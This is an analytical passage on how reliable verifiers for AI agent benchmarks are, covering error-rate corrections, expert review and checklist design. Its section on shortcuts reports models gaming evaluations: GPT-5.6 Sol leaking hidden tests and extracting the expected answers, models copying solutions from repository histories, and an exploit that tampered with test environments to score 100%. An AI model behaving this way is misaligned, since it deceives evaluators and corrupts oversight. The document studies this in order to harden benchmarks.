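If evaluators know both error rates, they can estimate the true pass rate. Let $p$ be the share of runs that are really sound, $r$ the false-rejection rate (the share of sound work that the verifier fails) and $a$ the false-acceptance rate (the share of unsound work that it passes). The observed pass rate $q$ consists of sound work that the verifier accepts and unsound work that slips through:

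$$q = p(1 - r) + (1 - p)a$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $q - a = p(1 - r - a)$, and therefore

$$p = \frac{q - a}{1 - r - a}$$

Take an observed pass rate of 24%, a false-rejection rate of 10% and a false-acceptance rate of 5%. The true rate is

$$p = \frac{0.24 - 0.05}{1 - 0.10 - 0.05} = \frac{0.19}{0.85} \approx 0.224$$

or 22.4%. It may seem odd that the true rate is below the observed one when the verifier is twice as likely to reject sound work as to accept unsound work. But there is far more unsound work. Out of 1,000 runs, the verifier would reject about 22 of the 224 sound ones and accept about 39 of the 776 unsound ones.

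With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when a third of the work is sound. Agents that succeed less often than that score too high and agents that succeed more often score too low, so the differences between agents look smaller than they are. If one agent really succeeds 20% of the time and another 80%, their observed rates are 22% and 73%, which shrinks the gap from 60 points to 51.

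The formula applies only to pass/fail verdicts, and evaluators should remove broken tasks first, because no work on them can be sound. It also needs error rates measured on similar work. In the retail study, error rates from one configuration were badly wrong for another. The verifier accepted 99 of the 142 completed runs (69.7%) in the second configuration. With the error rates from the first (39.4% and 17.4%), the formula estimates that about 70% of those runs were correct, but only 51 (35.9%) were. The verifier had accepted 58% of the unsound runs, compared with 39% in the first configuration.

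A low pass rate limits how often a verifier can have accepted bad work. On the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam in June, the main configurations fully passed only four of about 600 runs. A false-acceptance rate of 5% would have produced around 30 passes even if none of the work was sound, so the real rate on that tier must have been far lower. The rate could be higher on the rest of the benchmark, because tasks are in the hardest tier when agents fail them, and a task with a lenient verifier would probably have ended up in an easier tier.

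### Why the audit's 10.7% does not fit the formula

Dong and colleagues report that 10.7% of the work marked as failed was sound. The formula instead uses the percentage of all sound work that was marked as failed. Because the denominators differ, one figure can be large while the other is small.

Suppose an audit finds that 10.7% of an agent's failures are false rejections, and all of its passes are sound. If the agent passes 240 of 1,000 runs, about 81 of its 760 failures are sound runs that the verifier wrongly rejected. That is 81 of 321 sound runs, a false-rejection rate of 25%. If a stronger agent passes 800 of 1,000 runs and the audit again finds 10.7%, only about 21 of its 200 failures are sound, and the false-rejection rate is 21 out of 821, or 2.6%.

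An evaluator could also use the 10.7% to correct a score directly, by adding the wrongly failed runs back. At an observed pass rate of 24%, this adds 8.1 percentage points (10.7% of the 76% that failed). But the evaluator must also subtract the unsound passes. The true rate is 24 + 8.1 − 2.4 = 29.7% if 10% of passes are unsound, and 24 + 8.1 − 9.6 = 22.5% if 40% are. Without checking a sample of passes, the evaluator can't tell whether the true rate is above or below the published one.

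### Shortcuts and the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Correcting for random errors does not help much when the agent looks for weaknesses in the check. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, met this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. It considers a model to be cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows.

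GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
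|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting the cheating runs as failures shows how often the model did the task as intended, but a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so the 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. If METR missed any cheating, those runs count as successes in all three estimates.

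According to METR, the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks probably affect how often a model cheats. Rewriting the instructions can therefore change a benchmark's result even if the agent's capability stays the same.

### Keeping the answer out of reach

The simplest defence is to hide the answer from the agent, as Agents' Last Exam does with its reference folder. But answers can leak in less obvious ways. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that KernelBench, a benchmark for fast programs on graphics processors, left the correct results in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them instead of calculating them. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly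 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The verifier also needs protection from tampering. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. All three benchmarks ran their tests in an environment that the submission could modify, then relied on the output for scoring. Agents' Last Exam avoids this for most tasks by fetching the files and scoring them on another machine. The rest, which it scores inside the agent's virtual machine, may be more exposed, because an agent that altered the software there could in principle change the printed score.

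Hiding the reference does not help if the task and its solution are already in the model's training data. Sun and colleagues therefore keep most of their tasks private. They plan to move private tasks into the public set over time and retire old public ones. A model can't have memorised an unpublished task, but companies that run the private tasks still have to send the requests to the model's provider.

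However, keeping verifiers private prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes in them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues audited only public tasks and found defects in a third of them. Unless the benchmark's own reviewers were stricter with the private tasks, those tasks probably still have similar defects that only the builders can find.

### Evidence that the agent did the work

Some deliverables are easy to fake because the input already looks like the output, so a vision model checks the bird video for a real keying edit. For the sound-synthesis task, the model checks whether a screenshot shows a synthesizer or an audio program with tracks in it, and whether it shows signs of actual work, such as notes entered in an editor or controls moved from their starting positions.

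These questions catch a blank window or an unrelated picture. They are less effective against an agent that opens a finished demonstration project and takes a screenshot of it. The agent also supplies the screenshot, so it chooses what to show. A log that the harness records independently would be harder to fake, but it could show only that the agent used the program, not that the program produced the sound.

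The skeletal-animation task, with the singing character, has a stronger check because it connects the agent's two files, an editable Blender project and a preview video. If the verifier compared only the preview with the expected motion, an agent could match that motion almost exactly by submitting a copy of the reference video it was given.

To catch a copied video, the verifier opens the project, renders the animation again and compares the result with the preview. A copied video fails this comparison if the character in the project is motionless. The verifier also requires an animated rig (the movable skeleton), checks part of the skeleton and uses a vision model to judge whether the poses look natural. An agent that placed the original video on a flat screen inside the Blender scene might still pass the comparison, but it would also have to pass the other checks.

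Replay shows only that the two files agree. Claude Code's shortened preview could have matched its project perfectly and still left out most of the performance, so the verifier also has to compare the motion with a hidden reference. Replay could also work for other deliverables that come with their source. A verifier could regenerate a report from its spreadsheet, or rebuild a program from its code, and check that the result matches what the agent submitted.

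### Trying the check on good and bad work

Like EngiWorld's builders, Zhang, Bai and colleagues test verifiers with work whose quality they already know, but they use a more systematic set of submissions, which they derive from the reference solution. Take an invented task in which the agent must cancel a booking and refund $120:

| Submission | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
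| The reference solution | Pass | The verifier or its setup is faulty |
| No action at all | Fail | An agent can pass without working |
| Cancels the booking but refunds $110 | Fail | The verifier ignores the amount |
| Looks up the booking twice, then does everything correctly | Pass | The verifier punishes a harmless difference |

The researchers then delete one check from the verifier and see whether any submission gets a different verdict. If none does, the set of submissions is too weak to test that check. Finally, they repeat everything three times, because some verifiers give different verdicts on identical work. The model judge that scores MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, gave different verdicts on 72 of 500 tasks when it graded the same answer twice.

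They applied this to 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, where an agent handles customers' requests. The verifier gave correct verdicts on every submission in 89 tasks. In 33 others, it accepted at least one near-miss, such as a solution with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. It caught only about half of the near-misses on those 33 tasks. In 23 of the remaining 24, it gave full marks to an agent that did nothing.

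That last fault was already known in 2025, when Zhu, Jin and colleagues showed that an agent that returns empty responses succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some customers ask for things the airline doesn't allow, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the correct response is to leave the database as it is. The verifier therefore passed an agent that had done nothing, just as it passed one that had understood the rules.

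Zhu, Jin and colleagues collected such cases into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its first part covers task validity, which means an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability being tested. Broken tasks and many shortcuts violate this. The second part covers outcome validity, which means a pass indicates success, so it deals with false rejections and false acceptances. The third covers what the builders should report. When they applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. Using it on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced an overestimate of the agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

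Many items in the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* take little effort to follow. Builders should include a program that solves every task automatically, to show that the tasks are solvable, and publish the score of an agent that does nothing. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), in which agents try to improve scientific models, applies the checklist by keeping the test data hidden and having a separate agent calculate the scores with the standard evaluator. Another agent inspects each run for gaming.

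A reference that passes its own check is weak evidence that other solutions can pass. The builders of the software suite with 28 defects therefore solved every case using only the instructions that agents receive, and recorded how close they came to the expected values. If an honest solution falls outside the tolerance, the tolerance or the instructions are wrong. They also compared failed attempts with one another. If several independent programs agree on an answer that differs from the reference, this suggests that the reference is wrong, although models trained on similar data can share a mistake.

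When a program has a formal specification, an agent can prove that the task is broken. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write software and prove mathematically that it works, also accepts proofs that no program could meet a requirement or that several requirements contradict each other. A computer checks these proofs, so an agent can't use this option to avoid a hard task. Spreadsheet and video tasks have no equally reliable check, so a person would have to review the agent's complaint.

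Verifiers written by a model would save a great deal of labour, but they have the opposite weakness of rejecting correct work. Zhang, Bai and colleagues built a system that writes verifiers, and these agreed with the official verdicts better than verifiers from seven general-purpose harnesses using the same model. Yet on Terminal-Bench they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A developer could use them to look for weak spots in an official verifier, but should not rely on them alone to fail work.

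### When a requirement on method is fair

An agent could remove the green screen from the bird video with a short Python script instead of DaVinci Resolve, the editing program that comes with the task. If the result is just as good, it isn't obvious that the verifier should reject it.

Dong and colleagues argue that a check should test exactly what the request states. If the request prescribes a program, a verifier that checks only the result gives credit for a skill the task was not meant to measure. If the request leaves the method open, the verifier should accept any method. By this rule, the coding test that required the name `get_annotation` was unfair because the request did not specify that name.

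A stated requirement is fair to the agent but may not be useful to the client. A graphical program is the intended main tool in 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, but Sun and colleagues found that agents often used scripts and shell commands instead. A benchmark that required the intended tool would reject some good deliverables, while one that ignored the method would reveal little about whether agents can use professional software.

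A useful test is whether the client would still accept the deliverable after learning how the agent made it. A manufacturer would refuse mould pressures the agent estimated without running the simulation, even if they were close, because the next estimate might not be. The manufacturer would hardly care whether the agent started the simulation with a mouse or a command.

Designers can often require a particular product instead of a particular method. The animation task requires an editable project with named bones, which another animator can use, so the agent can build it with a script instead of clicking through Blender's menus. The bird task could also require the editing project, so that a colleague could adjust the edges later. The verifier could then inspect the keying step in that file instead of asking a vision model whether an edit took place.

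A few requirements leave no trace in the deliverable, such as asking the finance director before filling in an ambiguous line of a tax form, so the verifier has to read the messages or the action log. If the purpose is to measure skill with a particular program, the benchmark can report that separately from the quality of the work. The scripted bird video would then keep its mark for quality, with a note that the agent did not use Resolve.

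## Quality that the checks do not capture

A verifier can apply each of its criteria correctly and still pass work that a professional would send back. Applying a criterion incorrectly is a different problem. For example, Dong and colleagues found that WebArena had failed an agent that correctly listed five posts. An expert would have judged the same criterion differently, so a better check of it would have helped.

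Suppose a client orders a logo that contains the company's name, uses two colours and stays legible at 16 pixels. An agent delivers a logo that meets all three requirements but looks almost exactly like a competitor's. A designer would agree that it meets the requirements and still reject it. Making the three checks more accurate would not help, because none of them tests for resemblance to other logos.

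### Choosing tasks that can be checked

This narrowing starts with the choice of tasks. Sun and colleagues admit a workflow to Agents' Last Exam only if it is representative of professional practice, complex and verifiable. Applying a colour filter to a video is a single edit, so it is too simple. Moving a running cheetah into footage of another race is complex enough, because the agent has to track the animal, cut it out, place it in the new scene and match the colours. Designing a role-playing game with monsters is not verifiable, so agents reproduce an existing game instead.

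Copying gives every agent the same target. It is also somewhat realistic, since many professionals spend much of their time turning other people's decisions into finished files.

The copying task does not test originality, taste or the choice of problem, because the original game's designer has already decided who will play it, how it will differ from other games, and which ideas to drop because they make it tedious. An agent gets full marks for faithfully copying a dull game and loses points for making it more enjoyable.

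Sun and colleagues hope an agent that passes the exam will be ready for sustained work in the profession, but passing supports that conclusion only for the kinds of work the exam includes.

Human grading loosens this restriction but doesn't remove it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from 64 categories of freelance work. They excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as search engine optimisation, work that evaluators can't easily judge on a web page, such as back-end development, and projects that require talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this benchmark, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that agents can take over whole professions.

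Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) shortened the requests in *GDPval* to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This suggests that working out what to do is part of the difficulty of a task. Automatic checks make that skill hard to test, because a fair check can only require what the request states. Adding checks therefore tends to mean adding detail to the request, which leaves the agent less to work out.

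### Better than the reference

A verifier that measures distance from a reference penalizes improvements as well as mistakes. Suppose the expert's still image in the green-screen task has a faint green fringe around the feathers. An agent that removes the fringe moves the bird's outline slightly inwards, so the outline overlaps less with the expert's and the agent's score falls. The lower score is correct if the request was to match the still, but a client who just wanted a good clip would prefer the agent's version.

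For a measurable quality such as weight, the designer can set a one-sided limit, so that a lighter part loses no points. EngiWorld's scale stops at the expert's result, so a part lighter than the expert's gains no extra points either. Designers cannot set such a limit for the humour of an advertisement.

Human evaluators can recognise an improvement without a formula. In the Remote Labor Index, they give a deliverable a score of 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, 2 if it is as good as the professional's, and 3 if it is better. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. It counts both scores equally, but agents can score above the human baseline of 1,000 on a separate Elo rating.

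### Complete but incoherent

In an invented example, a consulting report examines whether a furniture maker should start exporting to a new country. The rubric requires the size of the market, three competitors, the import duty, the expected profit margin and a clear recommendation. The report gets every fact right and makes a clear recommendation, so it meets the rubric. But the margin before duty is 4% of the price and the duty is 6%, and the report still recommends exporting, which would lose the company money on every chair.

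A rubric author who foresaw this could add a criterion that the recommendation must follow from the margin after duty. However, a long report can contradict itself in too many ways to list. A general criterion such as "the argument is coherent" would cover them all, but it requires the broad judgement that the rubric was meant to replace.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project. They found that a deliverable could satisfy every listed item and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design, though they give no figure for how often this happened. They switched to one overall judgement as a result.

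Visual stories can fail in the same way. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (Ren, Feng et al., 2026) describes a brief for an animation in which two otters on a railway journey swap matching suitcases. Design Anything, the researchers' own harness for design agents, received credit for all 14 requested items when it ran with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But in the final keyframe each otter still has the other's suitcase, so the story never resolves. Codex also received credit for all 14 items, but it used the same image for two phases of the action.

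### Correct but hard to maintain

A workbook can update correctly when its inputs change and still be hard for the next person to edit. Suppose it calculates a whole sales forecast in one 600-character formula, with columns named "x1" and "x2". The total is right, but a colleague who has to add a product will struggle to find where it belongs.

A verifier could limit the length of formulas, but an agent could then split the calculation into 20 equally obscure steps. A more direct test would be to give the workbook to a second agent, ask it to add a product, and check whether the new total is correct. This would require another run for every deliverable, and a workbook that an agent can easily edit may still be hard for a person to edit.

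Software maintainers already make this judgement routinely when they decide which patches (proposed changes to the code) to merge into a project's official version. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed patches that AI agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 of these patches. They would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the share between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

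Maintainers sometimes reject good human work, so METR also had them review human-written patches and divided the agents' acceptance rate by the human one. For example, if maintainers accepted 80% of the human patches and 40% of the agent patches that passed the checks, the adjusted acceptance rate would be 40/80 = 50%.

These rejections had different causes, only some of which better tests could catch. daily.dev's summary of the study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to deliver the core function as reasons for rejection. A patch that leaves the original fault in place is a false acceptance that better tests could catch, and The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors like this. A patch that works but is badly written passed correctly, because the tests only check what the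 program does. METR's figure of one half therefore overstates how often patches that pass good tests would be rejected.

The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the patch after getting comments. METR does not take the result as evidence of a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current agents may write code that maintainers like better.

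### What experts agree on in GDPval

GDPval uses expert comparisons instead of a checklist. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the 2025 paper, matched or beat the human deliverable 47.6% of the time.

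The experts could consider anything that matters in their field, including style and structure, which makes disagreement likely. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so two competent people could reasonably prefer different files.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues record a preference for the model's deliverable as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. For two graders with scores $H$ and $A$, the agreement on one deliverable is

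$$1 - |H - A|$$

Pairs of experts averaged 70.8%. An automated grader based on GPT-5 averaged 65.7% against the experts.

Much of the agreement would occur by chance, as with the bankers' verdicts, so the gap of five points matters more than its size suggests. If there are no ties and the model's deliverable wins 35% of the time, random choices in that proportion would agree on 54.5% of comparisons. The experts' agreement rate is 16.3 points above that level and the automated grader's is 11.2 points above it, or about two-thirds of the experts' margin.

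The automated grader also agreed less with the experts on work by the stronger OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. It could not reliably grade 12 tasks, such as those requiring internet access, and the comparison leaves these out. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

A deliverable can lose a comparison and still be usable. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic and preferred 23% to the human version. The remaining 48% or so were acceptable but weaker. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so at most about 18% of all its deliverables were bad or catastrophic (29% of the remaining 61%).

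### What clients would accept in the Remote Labor Index

GPT-5 did far worse on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index had to decide whether a client would accept the work. In the original results, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects to that standard, and the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5%. The projects themselves probably explain more of the difference from GDPval than the standard does. These freelance projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, and many involved animation, architecture or games, which were much harder for agents than documents were.

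Three evaluators judged each deliverable and the majority decided. They agreed 94.4% of the time on whether the work was acceptable, which mainly shows that most failures were obvious. Nearly everything failed, and even two evaluators who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would agree 94.2% of the time.

When evaluators instead chose between two agents' deliverables, with ties allowed, they gave the same answer only 56.9% of the time. They chose opposite winners in 5.9% of cases, and in the other 37.2% one evaluator called a tie while the other picked a winner. GDPval's formula gives half credit for those split cases, which puts agreement at 56.9 + 18.6 = 75.5%. This is close to the 70.8% for GDPval's experts, although the two studies compare different things.

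Agents have improved since then. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 completes 16.1% of jobs, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. People still judge every deliverable, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the July 2026 results, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. If evaluators accepted 16.1% of the work at random, they would agree only 73% of the time, so an agreement of 94% would now be much stronger evidence that they can recognise good work.

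### Nine automatic scores and twelve designers

Model judges make more mistakes about visual style than about numbers, but even accurate judgements of separate features may not predict a client's choice. Ren and colleagues' benchmark lets researchers compare the two. It has 228 design tasks, each asking for 6, 14 or 24 items, and nine automatic measures. Twelve professional designers also compared complete sets of deliverables from 185 of the tasks, without knowing which system had made each set. They chose the set they would rather hand to the client, making 1,019 choices in total.

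OpenDesign and JarvisHub, two rival design agents that ran with the same language model, show the largest conflict. OpenDesign scored higher on eight of the nine automatic measures, but the designers clearly preferred JarvisHub:

| | OpenDesign | JarvisHub |
|---|---|---|
| Requested items delivered | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Factual constraints satisfied | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| Consistency of visual style across the set | 88.3 | 65.4 |
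| Aesthetics, as published | 82.3 | 80.2 |
| Aesthetics, without the penalty for missing items | 86.5 | 91.6 |
| Estimated designer preference | 21.8% | 49.1% |

(The last row is the estimated chance of winning against another of the five configurations in the study, chosen at random.)

Part of the conflict comes from how the benchmark combines its measurements. A vision model grades the images on technical quality, aesthetics, text and how well they meet the needs of the field. The benchmark then multiplies each average score by the share of items delivered. JarvisHub left out about an eighth of the items, so it lost about an eighth of its marks on all four measures. Dividing the published scores by the delivery rates puts JarvisHub ahead on all four. Claude Opus 4.8 also ranked JarvisHub above OpenDesign when grading the images from 15 tasks without the penalty. The designers apparently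 penalized missing items less than the formula does.

The score for consistent style, which covers properties such as shared colours and typefaces, is harder to dismiss. In a test, the judgements of the model that scored it matched the designers' on 92.3% of the items on which two designers had agreed. OpenDesign's sets were therefore probably more uniform, as the score indicated. The designers still preferred the other sets, perhaps because uniformity matters little if the individual images are weak.

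A strict pass rate did no better at predicting the designers' choices. Ren and colleagues count a task as passed if every requested category is filled, the critical constraints hold and the documents are long enough. By this rule, Design Anything passed 123 tasks with DeepSeek and OpenDesign passed 121, but the designers chose Design Anything in 82% of direct comparisons between the two.

Ren and colleagues developed Design Anything, so its results need independent confirmation. This matters less for the comparison between the other two systems. But each system ran only once per task, and some fields had only two designers. The designers chose between whole sets, so the study can't show which properties determined their choices.

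### Combining checks with expert review

Experts are an imperfect standard too. If two experts often disagree about which report is better, a low match between an automatic score and one expert's judgment may be due as much to the expert as to the score. A script at least applies the same rule to every deliverable, however many it checks.

Checks are also good at enforcing a minimum standard. Mazeika and colleagues analysed about 400 evaluations and found corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% of the deliverables and incomplete work in 35.7%. The two groups can overlap, so between 36% and 53% of the deliverables had at least one of these problems. A script could catch many of these problems, such as a video that lasts eight seconds when the client asked for eight minutes, without judging aesthetic quality.

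Simple checks can also improve the experts' opinion of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting them. The new instructions eliminated the black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDF files and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

Better checks would also save a lot of review time. A GDPval task takes an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt takes 109. Suppose GPT-5 tries each task once, which takes it about 4.5 minutes, and an expert reviews the result and redoes the 61% that do not win. The average time is

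$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. If an automatic check could instantly identify the winning deliverables, the 109 minutes would disappear, the average would fall to 251 minutes and the work would go 1.6 times as fast.

No current check is that reliable, but evaluators can estimate how often a check disagrees with experts by having experts review a random sample of its results. Suppose agents pass 60% of a benchmark's tasks, and experts would accept 50 of 100 randomly chosen passes. The estimated share of tasks with acceptable work is 0.60 × 0.50 = 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 36%. At GDPval's pace of over an hour per comparison, reviewing the 100 passes would take about 180 hours. GDPval used nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. Evaluators should also sample some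 failures, because experts may accept work that the checks reject.

They would have to measure the correction again for new models because, as with the verifier for the retail tasks, a correction measured on one system may not fit another. daily.dev's summary also mentions weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate is rising more slowly than the test scores. If that is right, an old correction would make newer agents look better than they are.
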